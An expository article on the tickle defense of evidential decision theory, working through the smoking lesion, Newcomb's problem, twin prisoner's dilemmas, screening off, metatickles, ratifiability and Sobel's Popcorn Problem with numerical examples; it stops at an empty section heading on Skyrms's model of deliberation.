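# The Tickle Defense: Self-Knowledge and Correlated Choices in Decision Theory

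## Evidential and causal decision theory, and what it means to screen off a correlation

The tickle defense is an argument in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. It defends evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Critics object that EDT goes wrong when an act is a symptom of something bad but not a cause of it. An agent who follows EDT will avoid the act, even though avoiding it does nothing about the underlying condition. Defenders reply that a person who knows her own desires has usually noticed signs of the condition in herself before she acts, so she learns nothing new from the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the name comes from the assumption that the hidden cause produces a noticeable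 "tickle", such as a craving.

EDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed one's credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) about what the act cannot influence.

### The two rules

Both rules score an act by multiplying the value of each of its possible outcomes by a probability and adding up the products. They differ in which probability they use.

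A student deciding whether to study for an exam shows why this matters. In the textbook chapter's version, she values passing without studying at 5, passing after studying at 1, failing without studying at −2 and failing after studying at −8. She reasons that whether she is going to pass or fail, she is better off not having studied, so she decides not to study. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled, when studying makes passing more likely. If she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

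EDT turns this repair into a general rule. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for an act, U for the value of the two together, and P(S | A) for the agent's credence in S on the supposition that she does A:

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S), summed over the states S

CDT gives the same answer about the student, because studying influences whether she passes. But P(S | A) can differ from P(S) even when A has no influence on S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next but doesn't influence it. CDT is meant to ignore correlations of this kind and count only an act's influence.

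To show exactly where the rules separate, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, split each state into two parts. Call the part that the act cannot influence F (for "fixed") and the part that it can influence D (for "downstream"). Then:

EDT value of A = Σ P(F | A) × [Σ P(D | F, A) × U(A, F, D)]

CDT value of A = Σ P(F) × [Σ P(D | F, A) × U(A, F, D)]

The outer sums run over F and the inner sums over D. The terms in square brackets are the same in both formulas, so the only difference is that EDT weights them by P(F | A) and CDT by P(F). Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent lets the supposition that she does A change her probabilities for things A cannot affect.

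CDT has several formulations. Some replace EDT's conditional probability with the probability of a conditional ("if I were to do A, S would obtain"). Others, like the formula above, build the causal facts into the states. They all give the same results in ordinary cases, including all the ones below.

If P(F | A) equals P(F) for every act A and every F, each act gets the same score under both rules. Proponents of the tickle defense can therefore leave EDT unchanged, but they need to show that the two probabilities are equal for an agent who knows enough about herself.

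### Three cases where the rules seem to disagree

**The smoking lesion.** When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers get cancer more often, tobacco companies promoted the idea that some genetic condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. This was false, but it makes a good thought experiment, in which the condition is often a lesion. Suppose an agent believes it. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and she is 80% confident that she will get cancer if she smokes and 20% confident if she doesn't. With these figures, which come from the textbook chapter, EDT scores smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. So EDT seems to recommend that she give up smoking, even though she believes it does her no harm.

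CDT evaluates both options using her same credence in cancer, p. Smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10p and abstaining has −10p, so smoking is better by 1, the value of the cigarette's pleasure, for any p.

**Newcomb's problem.** The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice, and put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it guessed she would one-box and nothing if it guessed she would two-box. If she trusts the predictor to be right 95% of the time, and value is proportional to money, EDT scores one-boxing at 950,000 and two-boxing at 51,000. CDT recommends two-boxing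 at any level of trust, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking the clear box as well adds 1,000 dollars either way. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without settling it.

**The twin prisoner's dilemma.** Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. Each cares only about her own sentence. CDT recommends confessing because it shortens her sentence whatever the other does. Suppose the two think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will choose as she does. EDT then assigns confessing an expected value of 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and silence 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so it recommends silence. With these prison terms, EDT recommends silence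 whenever the confidence in a match is above two thirds.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the last two cases are the same problem. He replaced the prison terms with Newcomb's money. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* does not take the thousand. The other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction. Nobody has to make an actual prediction, and the timing doesn't matter, as long as some process that the agent cannot affect tends to match her choice. The decision of someone like her is such a process.

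The likeness does not have to be close, either. Lewis calculated that, when value is proportional to money, the two rules conflict as soon as the agent's estimate of the process's reliability (averaged over her two possible choices) exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the correlated prize is a thousand times the sure one, so even a small difference in its probability is worth more than the sure prize. An evidential case for cooperating with someone can therefore rest on quite a weak correlation, provided that the other person's choice affects the payoff enough. Lewis himself thought that one should take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are.

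### The charge of managing the news

Lewis also gave the objection to EDT its best-known wording. In *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988), a reprint of a 1981 paper, he wrote that the noncausal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". The clearest example is the smoker who quits for fear of the lesion. She already has the lesion or lacks it, so by abstaining she gives up a pleasure to avoid a piece of bad evidence, without changing her chance of getting cancer. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, explains the complaint as being that EDT favors acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

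Robert Stalnaker had made the same point years earlier in a letter to Lewis, written in 1972 and published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). If an act is evidence for a desirable state but contributes nothing to it, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. The letter also contains an early smoking case. A man considers two hypotheses equally likely, that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker added the condition that, if the genetic hypothesis is true, the man has no independent way to find out whether he has that temperament. The tickle defense challenges this condition, because a man who could tell how nervous he was, or how much he wanted a cigarette, would have his evidence about the disposition before he decided whether to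 smoke.

How much the charge damages EDT depends on the example used to support it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the charge but think Newcomb's problem is poor support for it. The right answer to that problem is disputed, and some theories recommend one-boxing without treating the act as news. The lesion case is more awkward for EDT because hardly anyone wants to defend quitting. For the same reason, the tickle defense developed around medical examples.

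### Common causes and screening off

The idea that makes the defense precise comes from the philosophy of science. Hans Reichenbach, in a book that came out in 1956 after his death, introduced the term "screening off", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) recounts. A factor K screens off A from X when, once K is known, learning A does not change the probability of X:

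P(X | A, K) = P(X | K)

The standard example is a barometer. A storm often follows a fall in the mercury, so someone who can see only the barometer should expect rain when the mercury falls. A drop in air pressure causes both the fall in the mercury and the storm, and the barometer has no effect on the weather. Once the observer knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer gives no further evidence about the storm. If it is broken and the mercury hasn't moved, a storm is as likely as if it had worked.

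Air pressure here is a common cause, a factor that influences both of two correlated things. With arrows for causal influence, the graph has three variables:

A ← K → X

There is no arrow between A and X, yet they are correlated, because each carries information about K. Reichenbach's common cause principle generalizes from this. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives it, if two events occur together more often than chance would have it, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause that screens off one from the other, and so does its absence. (Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, notably from quantum mechanics.)

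All three decision problems fit the graph:

| Case | Act (A) | Correlated fact (X) | Common cause (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoking | Getting cancer | The lesion |
| Newcomb's problem | Taking one box | A million in the opaque box | Whatever in the chooser the predictor went by |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Staying silent | The twin's silence | The make-up the two share |

If the smoker knew K, EDT would agree with CDT that she should smoke, without any change to EDT's rule. Suppose that cancer strikes 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke, and that seven in eight smokers have the lesion, compared with one in eight non-smokers. These figures give exactly her original credences of 80% and 20% (for smoking, 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8). If a scan then shows that she has the lesion, EDT scores smoking at 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 =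 −8 and abstaining at 0.9 × (−10) = −9. If the scan shows that she doesn't have it, smoking scores 0 and abstaining −1. In both cases smoking scores higher by 1, the same margin as under CDT.

People deciding whether to light a cigarette haven't had the scan. For EDT to give them the same advice without it, something they do know must take the place of the lesion. Reichenbach's work suggests a candidate, because an intermediate step screens off a correlation just as a common cause does. If K influences A only through some state T (K → T → A), then someone who knows T learns nothing more about K from A. In the tickle defense, T is a felt desire.

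Whether the substitution works depends on the details, and the theory of common causes gives two reasons for care. First, when A and X have two separate common causes, knowing one of them generally leaves a correlation that runs through the other. So an agent who knows her craving, but not some second route from the lesion to smoking, may still learn something from the fact that she smokes. Second, a common cause often comes in degrees, and knowing it roughly need not screen off a correlation that knowing it exactly would. Someone who knows only that the pressure fell may still learn more from the barometer, since a large drop in the mercury indicates a large fall in pressure. Likewise, an agent may know that she feels some desire to smoke without knowing how strong it is.

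Newcomb's problem raises a different difficulty because its usual statement seems to rule out any screening off. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. One is that nothing the chooser knows while deliberating, including private knowledge such as an initial inclination toward one box, should change her credence that the prediction is correct, given the act she chooses. If this condition holds, her self-knowledge does not weaken the correlation between her act and the contents of the box. The lesion story has no such condition on the smoker's desires. The version on the forum LessWrong specifies that no further correlation remains once the lesion is held fixed, but it does not specify what the smoker can tell about herself.

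We can't yet conclude that the defense removes the correlation only in the medical case. The graph is the same for all three cases, and stipulating that choosers know so little about their own motives doesn't make it true of real ones. If knowing what drives her choice screens off a smoker's act from her lesion, it might equally screen off a prisoner's silence from her twin's. It remains to be settled which correlations survive once the agent takes account of what she knows about herself. If only some do, we also need to know whether any principle separates them, besides a preference for verdicts that let us smoke and still collect the million.

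## How knowing one's own desires removes a correlation

Applied to a smoker who believes the lesion story, the tickle defense runs as follows:

1. The lesion affects whether she smokes only by affecting her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. So, given what she knows, smoking and cancer are independent: whether she smokes is no evidence about whether she will get cancer.
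4. EDT uses her credences given everything she knows. Cancer is equally probable whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends the one she enjoys, which is smoking.

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), calls the first premise "mental causation" and the second "transparency". Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the step from them to the third line. Let K be the lesion, T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A smoking and X cancer. By premise 1, people with the same beliefs and desires are equally likely to smoke whether or not they have the lesion:

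P(A | T, K) = P(A | T, not-K)

By premise 2 she is already certain of T, so all her credences take it into account, and for her A and K are independent. Independence is symmetric. If learning K would not change her probability for A, learning A will not change her probability for K. And if smoking is evidence about cancer only by being evidence about the lesion, then:

P(X | A, T) = P(X | T)

So T screens off smoking from cancer.

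The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), based premise 1 on an assumption about rational action. He assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to perform an act by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best, and that she believes it works this way. Huttegger quotes this assumption in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). Her belief is what matters for EDT, whatever the biology turns out to be, because the formula uses her credences.

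A lesion might instead alter how she turns beliefs and desires into a choice. Eells thought a rational agent could neglect this possibility because, in a passage Khan quotes, the influence of whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, "will be overwhelming". This is easy to accept for a lesion that makes people crave nicotine, but one could describe a different lesion for which it is false.

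### Where the argument and its name come from

Khan traces the "tickle" in the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser feels a tickle in his left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once he has noticed whether his finger tickles, taking one box gives him no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra thousand dollars. Real choosers have no such signal, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires (the "metatickle").

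Khan cites David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, both causal decision theorists, for the labels "tickle" and "metatickle". Skyrms counts himself among the founders of CDT in his *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Eells's book. The argument itself came from evidential decision theorists. Eells had written his doctoral dissertation on Newcomb's problem and EDT in 1980, two years before the book. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, defended it in a 1981 paper without mentioning common causes. He relied on the agent's ability to anticipate the credences and desires she will have at the end of deliberation, which also underlies his notion of a ratifiable choice.

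Eells says in his introduction that he believes the correct act in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, and that he disagrees only with the philosophers who conclude that EDT's rule must be rejected. He set out to show that the rule gives the same prescriptions as CDT in general. Jeffrey, according to Skyrms, also thought that CDT gave the right answer. These early defenders therefore wanted the correlation to disappear in Newcomb's problem as much as in the lesion case. Anyone who wants EDT to recommend smoking *and* taking one box has a different aim, and has to explain why the argument removes the correlation in the lesion case but not in Newcomb's problem.

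### A worked example

Suppose an agent thinks that one person in five has the lesion. She also believes the following:

- 90% of people with the lesion feel a desire to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it.
- People with the desire smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the lesion.
- Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke.

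Smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer costs 100.

Start with a version of this agent who somehow has no idea whether she has the desire. By her figures, 18% of people have both the lesion and the desire, 2% have the lesion only, 8% have the desire only, and 72% have neither. The share of people who smoke is 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.282, and the share who smoke and have the lesion is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.146. So:

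P(lesion | smoking) = 0.146 / 0.282 ≈ 0.52

P(lesion | abstaining) = 0.054 / 0.718 ≈ 0.075

The chance of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, which gives:

P(cancer | smoking) ≈ 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28

P(cancer | abstaining) ≈ 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.925 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08

EDT scores smoking at about 10 − 28 = −18 and abstaining at about −8, so it recommends that she abstain.

Now let her notice that she wants a cigarette. Of the 26% of people with the desire, 18 points have the lesion, so her probability of having it rises to 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. Smoking doesn't raise it further:

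P(lesion | desire, smoking) = (0.18 × 0.8) / (0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The two 0.8s cancel because people with the desire smoke at the same rate whether or not they have the lesion. If she abstains, the two 0.2s cancel for the same reason. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36 whether or not she smokes, and smoking now scores 10 higher than abstaining.

| What she knows about her desire | P(cancer) if she smokes | P(cancer) if she abstains | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
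|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.08 | −18 | −8 |
| She has it | 0.36 | 0.36 | −26 | −36 |
| She lacks it | 0.06 | 0.06 | 4 | −6 |

(The last row keeps the value of smoking at 10 for comparison, although someone with no desire to smoke would presumably enjoy it less.)

Before the agent knows anything about her own desires, her probability of cancer is 0.14. When she notices the craving, it rises to 0.36 and stays there whether or not she smokes. This self-knowledge lowers the expected utility of both options, especially abstaining, which falls from −8 to −36. Abstaining looked good in the first row because it would have been evidence that she lacked the desire, since only about 7% of people who abstain have it. Now that she knows she has the desire, abstaining can't be evidence that she lacks it, so she can't use her choice to manage the news about cancer.

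With these numbers, EDT recommends smoking once she is about 90% sure that she has the desire, so she doesn't have to be certain. Some correlation remains, because smoking would still be slight evidence that she has the desire and abstaining would be evidence against it. But the difference in the probability of cancer is just under 0.10, and the pleasure of smoking outweighs it. With higher stakes, she would need to be surer of her desire. If the disutility of cancer were 1,000 instead of 100, a difference of 0.01 would be enough to make EDT recommend abstaining. The second premise therefore requires only enough self-knowledge for the payoffs involved, which matters because introspection is fallible.

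The argument is more sensitive to violations of the first premise. Suppose the lesion also affects smoking other than through the desire, so that among people with the desire, those with the lesion smoke with probability 0.9 and those without it with probability 0.6. The average is still about 0.8. But an agent who is certain of her desire now has a 40% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 21% chance if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining.

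### Frequencies and credences

The figures of 0.28 and 0.08 are still the rates of cancer among smokers and non-smokers in the whole population, and an insurer who knows only whether a customer smokes should use them. Ahmed's chapter on realistic decision problems explains why the customer herself shouldn't. He distinguishes statistical correlations, which are relative frequencies, from "subjective evidential relations in the form of conditional credences", and says that EDT relies only on the latter. The passage appears in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of questions and answers about cooperating with distant agents who make decisions in similar ways.

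EDT's formula uses the agent's own credences, so an empirical correlation, one observed across a population, affects her decision only through what she thinks it implies about her. If she knew only that she belonged to the population, she should probably adopt its cancer rates for smokers and abstainers as her credences. But she knows she is one of the people who want to smoke, and in that group smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often. There is therefore no subjective correlation between her act and her health, even though the empirical correlation in the whole population is unchanged.

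People who have just taken a painkiller are much more likely to have a headache than people who haven't. If EDT relied on such frequencies, it would advise people with headaches not to take painkillers. But someone with a headache already knows she has it, so taking the pill gives her no further evidence of it and makes it probable that the pain will soon stop. The lesion case differs in that the agent can't feel the lesion, only a desire that is evidence for it. By premise 1, though, her smoking carries information about the lesion only by carrying information about the desire, so once she feels the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

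This also suggests that the usual presentation of the smoking lesion as a counterexample is flawed. It gives the agent a utility for smoking, then has her calculate with population rates as if she didn't know whether she wanted to smoke. If she can assign 10 to the pleasure of a cigarette, she presumably has some idea that she wants one, and she should update on that before comparing her options. Eells separates acquiring relevant information from using the information one has to evaluate the options, and counts an act as rational if the agent does the second well. On this view, EDT doesn't need to be amended for the smoker, but she needs to include what she knows about herself in the information she uses.

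An agent who takes the population's rates as her own conditional credences will abstain under EDT. Ahmed's distinction alone doesn't show that she has made a mistake; showing that requires the two premises. The distinction also allows for the reverse case, in which a person's credences link her choice to some other fact without any recorded frequency. If she meets a stranger who seems to think exactly as she does, the absence of statistics about such pairs doesn't show that their choices are independent.

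Ahmed doesn't think that self-knowledge removes every correlation of this kind. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), Ahmed rejects most of the supposedly realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree, and admits only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating. Schwarz adds that neither theory's answer to those is obviously wrong. Eells, by contrast, wanted the two theories to agree in every case. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* takes a position like Ahmed's. It cites the tickle defense to explain why EDT lets the smoker smoke, but treats one's own choice as evidence about the choice of a near-copy. Holding both views requires explaining why the tickle defense's premises fit the lesion case but not the copy case.

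### Defending EDT without the conjunctive fork

The derivation from K and T relies on an assumption that Eells later gave up. Its last step moves from "smoking is no evidence about the lesion" to "smoking is no evidence about cancer". This step is valid if smoking and cancer are independent given the presence or absence of the lesion. Philosophers of science call a common cause that makes its effects independent in this way a *conjunctive fork*, and in his 1982 book Eells assumed that the common causes in the alleged counterexamples are of this kind.

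Knowing that a common cause is present doesn't always make its effects independent. Suppose the lesion is active in half of the people who have it. An active lesion produces the craving with probability 0.9 and, independently, cancer with probability 0.9. An inactive lesion produces each with probability 0.1. Among people with the lesion, those with the craving then have an 82% chance of cancer, and those without it have an 18% chance. Now suppose a woman has seen the lesion on a scan but doesn't know whether she has the craving. If people smoke at the same rates as before (0.8 with the craving and 0.1 without), smoking is still bad news for her, because her chance of cancer is 75% if she smokes and 30% if she abstains.

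One could restore a conjunctive fork in this example by treating the *active* lesion as the common cause. But such a finer description may not always exist, and EDT's defenders would prefer not to depend on one. The example also suggests that self-knowledge can avoid the problem. If the same woman knows about her craving, her chance of cancer is 82% whether or not she smokes. Knowing about the craving therefore screens off smoking from cancer, which knowing the scan result did not.

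Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT without the assumption. What remained, they argued, were presuppositions about rational deliberation, with none about the nature of causality. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a critic's account of this defense together with Eells's earlier ones. He wanted to show that CDT is not superfluous, as it would be if EDT gave the same advice to everyone who knew herself well enough. He identifies three key ideas:

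- A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows this.
- She is aware of all of these, or aware enough.
- Her choices may sometimes fail to produce the matching acts, but any such tendency is symmetric.

Write R for the description of her beliefs and desires. The first two ideas are meant to secure the following, for any fact X that her act doesn't cause:

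P(X | she chooses A, R) = P(X | she chooses not-A, R)

The common cause no longer appears in the formula. If her choice results entirely from things she already knows, it gives her no evidence about X, whatever the causal structure behind X. Read strictly, this implies that she also knows what she will choose, and EDT has no conditional credence to use for an act to which she gives probability zero. So she must remain at least slightly unsure of what she will do. Armendt adds that neither of the two ideas is an obvious principle of practical rationality, but he doesn't pursue this and criticizes the third instead.

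The third is necessary because choosing and acting can come apart. A woman may decide not to smoke and absent-mindedly light a cigarette. Her decision might be independent of the lesion while her slip is a symptom of it. Armendt formulates a condition of "symmetric fallibility" that would rule this out:

P(A, she chooses not-A, R, X) = P(not-A, she chooses A, R, X)

and the same with not-X in place of X. Slips into smoking and slips out of smoking are then equally probable among people who get cancer, and also among people who don't. They cancel, and the act carries exactly as much information about X as the choice does, which is none. Eells and Sober's own version requires the agent to believe that if she slips, the direction of the slip is random with respect to the outcome.

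Armendt's counterexample is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner thinks he might fail to carry out his choice, and that if he slips, the other is likely to slip as well. The slips don't come from a prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing his own doesn't remove the correlation.

EDT can still recommend silence if the prisoners occasionally fail to act as they decided. Take the earlier prison terms of one year each for joint silence, five each for joint confession, and eight for silence alone. Suppose that both prisoners are sure to decide to confess, that each has a 1% chance of staying silent by mistake, and that if one makes the mistake, the other does so with probability 0.9. EDT then scores silence at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−8) = −1.7 and confessing at about −5. It therefore recommends silence, although both prisoners have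 complete self-knowledge and each acts as intended 99% of the time.

Eells and Sober replied to cases like this that an agent should regard her problem as one to which standards of rational decision apply. She can't do so if she thinks that her act will match the outcome however she deliberates. So to the extent that CDT does better than EDT, they argued, she shouldn't apply those standards to her situation. Armendt answered that slips make deliberation pointless only in the extreme case where just one act is possible. He added that even if the appropriateness of decision theory did come in degrees, EDT would still fail in problems where that degree is considerable.

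The prison figures support Armendt. Eells and Sober's reply works only if EDT's failure shrinks as deliberation gains control over the act. Here deliberation almost always controls the act, yet EDT's advice still differs from CDT's. Rare slips have this effect because the prisoner is sure he will decide to confess. He could then end up silent only by slipping, so his credence conditional on silence depends entirely on what happens when people slip. An evidentialist could respond by evaluating decisions instead of acts, since the first two ideas already make the decision uninformative. EDT would then recommend deciding to confess. But this changes what the rule applies to, and the defense was meant to leave the rule alone. Huttegger, who defends a later version of the argument, accepts a similar limit, namely that the two theories conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

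Slips matter much less in the lesion case. Suppose the smoker knows she has the desire, and that 80% of people with the desire decide to smoke and 20% decide to abstain, independently of the lesion. Suppose also that the lesion makes some of those who decided to abstain smoke anyway, and that nobody else slips. With the payoffs of 10 and 100, EDT still recommends smoking unless the lesion overturns more than half of the decisions to abstain. A lesion that powerful would be more like a compulsion than an occasional lapse, which would give some force to Eells and Sober's doubt about whether the person is still making a decision.

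## Knowledge of one's own reasoning: metatickles, ratifiability and deliberation

A smoker's craving is a single state that she can notice before she considers whether to smoke. The chooser in Newcomb's problem has no single state like this to go by. Nearly everyone who faces the boxes wants money, so knowing that she wants it doesn't tell her what the predictor foresaw. The predictor presumably relied on whatever makes people with that desire choose differently, such as how far they trust the prediction and which arguments about the puzzle convince them. She has to know all of this to screen off her act from the contents of the opaque box, which is why Eells's metatickle covers all her beliefs and desires and their strengths.

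This makes the defense harder to state. The craving can stay the same while the smoker thinks about it, but a chooser's beliefs about the boxes change as she deliberates. When she comes to expect to take one box, she becomes more confident that the million is there, and the metatickle has to describe that new confidence. Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument doesn't settle whether the relevant beliefs and desires are the ones she starts with or ones she reaches by deliberating, or how she would reach them.

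Versions of the defense differ in what the agent knows and when she knows it. Eells's 1982 version relies on her current beliefs and desires, while Jeffrey's relies on the ones she expects to end up with. In Eells's 1984 version, the agent comes to know herself gradually, by calculating, noticing which way the calculation inclines her, and calculating again.

Eells compared three kinds of metatickle defense and found weaknesses in all of them, though he thought one was stronger than the others. He also saw that such a defense covers only people who monitor their own deliberation closely, whereas "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*). Eells denied that any of this favored CDT, because he thought CDT needed a metatickle defense as well. The case of Death in Damascus, below, helps explain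 why.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed that an agent check a choice against the beliefs she would have after making it. He called an option *ratifiable* if, on the supposition that she will finally choose it, it is at least as desirable as every alternative. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." The test depends on distinguishing a decision from the act that normally follows it. Write a* for the final decision to do a, and V(b, given a*) for the EDT value of doing b on the supposition of that decision. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b:

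V(a, given a*) ≥ V(b, given a*)

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the chooser has settled on taking one box. The million is then 90% likely to be there. If the predictor relied on whatever produced her decision, a last-second departure from it is no evidence about the prediction, so the million would still be 90% likely even if she somehow took both boxes. Likewise, if she has settled on taking both boxes, the million is 10% likely whatever she then does.

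| Supposed final decision | P(million) | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

One-boxing is not ratifiable, because a chooser who had decided on it would do better by taking both. Two-boxing is ratifiable.

Plain EDT compares the 900,000 in the first row with the 101,000 in the second. Jeffrey's test reaches CDT's answer by comparing only figures in the same row. Knowing her decision screens off the agent's act from the prediction, but the decision itself is still correlated with the prediction. Deciding on one box is still much better news than deciding on both, so an EDT agent who thought of her options as decisions would still choose one box. Sobel classes ratificationism, the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones, as a revision of EDT and not a defense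 of it, because it replaces the instruction to maximize desirability with a different one.

Jeffrey endorsed the ratifiability doctrine in 1981 but, by Sobel's account, had abandoned it by the time he finished the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. He changed his mind because of van Fraassen's example of two prisoners who tend to slip together, each failing to carry out his decision. If one prisoner has decided to confess but stays silent after all, his silence is a sign that the other has slipped into silence too. Confessing therefore fails the ratifiability test and silence passes it, although Jeffrey was sure that confessing was the right choice.

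Sobel found these prisoners implausible. A stroke might stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to, but nobody would expect his partner to have a stroke too. Two similar people might both change their minds, but that doesn't count as a slip, because the test assumes that the decision is final.

Changing the formula can also repair the test. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms uses a definition on which an act is ratifiable if it has the highest *Savage* expected utility on the hypothesis that the agent performs it. The statistician Leonard Savage weighted outcomes by the probabilities of the states, without conditioning on the act being evaluated. On the hypothesis that a prisoner confesses, his partner's confession then has the same probability whichever act is being evaluated, and confessing is better whatever that probability is. This gives Jeffrey the verdict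 he wanted. But CDT weights states in essentially the same way, so an evidentialist who adopts the definition can hardly claim to have avoided CDT.

### The Popcorn Problem

Sobel used his own counterexample against both the metatickle defense and ratificationism. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go and look. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn. He considers himself so suggestible that he is nearly sure he will go if and only if the signal influences him. His going would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks it is obvious that the man should stay in his seat, since there is almost certainly nothing to buy.

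Sobel gives no exact figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Suppose also that the man's credence in popcorn is 0.95 given that he goes, 0.01 given that he stays, and 0.05 overall. Going then has an expected value of 9 under EDT, and staying about 0. Under CDT, going has an expected value of −9 and staying −0.25.

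Suppose he now deliberates as Eells described in 1984. His calculation favors going, so he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Sobel is willing to grant that the correlation between his act and the popcorn eventually disappears. By then, however, the man is nearly sure that there is popcorn, whether or not he goes. With a credence of 0.95 either way, going scores 9 and staying −4.75. His act is no longer evidence about the popcorn, but EDT still recommends going, even though the counter is probably empty.

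In Newcomb's problem this can't happen, because taking both boxes is *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever the opaque box contains. Once the correlation has gone, a dominant act has the higher expected utility at any credence. Neither act is dominant in the popcorn case, so it matters what the man believes when the correlation disappears. If his credence in popcorn is still 0.05, he should stay according to both rules. Sobel doubts that anyone would have tried the tickle defense if philosophers had noticed early on that dominance was incidental to the dispute.

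The ratifiability test also gives the wrong answer. If we suppose that the man has decided to go, only something like an accident would keep him in his seat, and an accident would be no evidence about popcorn. Going then scores 9 and staying −4.75, so going passes. If we suppose instead that he has decided to stay, finding himself on the way to the lobby would suggest that the signal had influenced him. Going then scores 9 and staying about 0, so staying fails.

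Eells replied that the Popcorn Problem is not a genuine counterexample, and there is a good case for his view. The man treats his going as a sign of popcorn because he thinks the signal would have caused it. But if he goes because he has calculated expected values, the signal need not have played any part. A man who understood this about his own reasoning would stop treating his going as a sign at the first step, while his credence in popcorn was still 0.05, and under EDT he would stay in his seat. The objection therefore works best against an agent who draws conclusions from the correlation before removing it.

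Sobel mentions another version of the case, in which a manager is good at predicting customers and stocks popcorn accordingly. The man's insight into his own reasoning doesn't so easily remove the link between his choice and whether there is popcorn. But it is also less obvious that he should stay, because a good predictor would have foreseen his calculation and ordered popcorn.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

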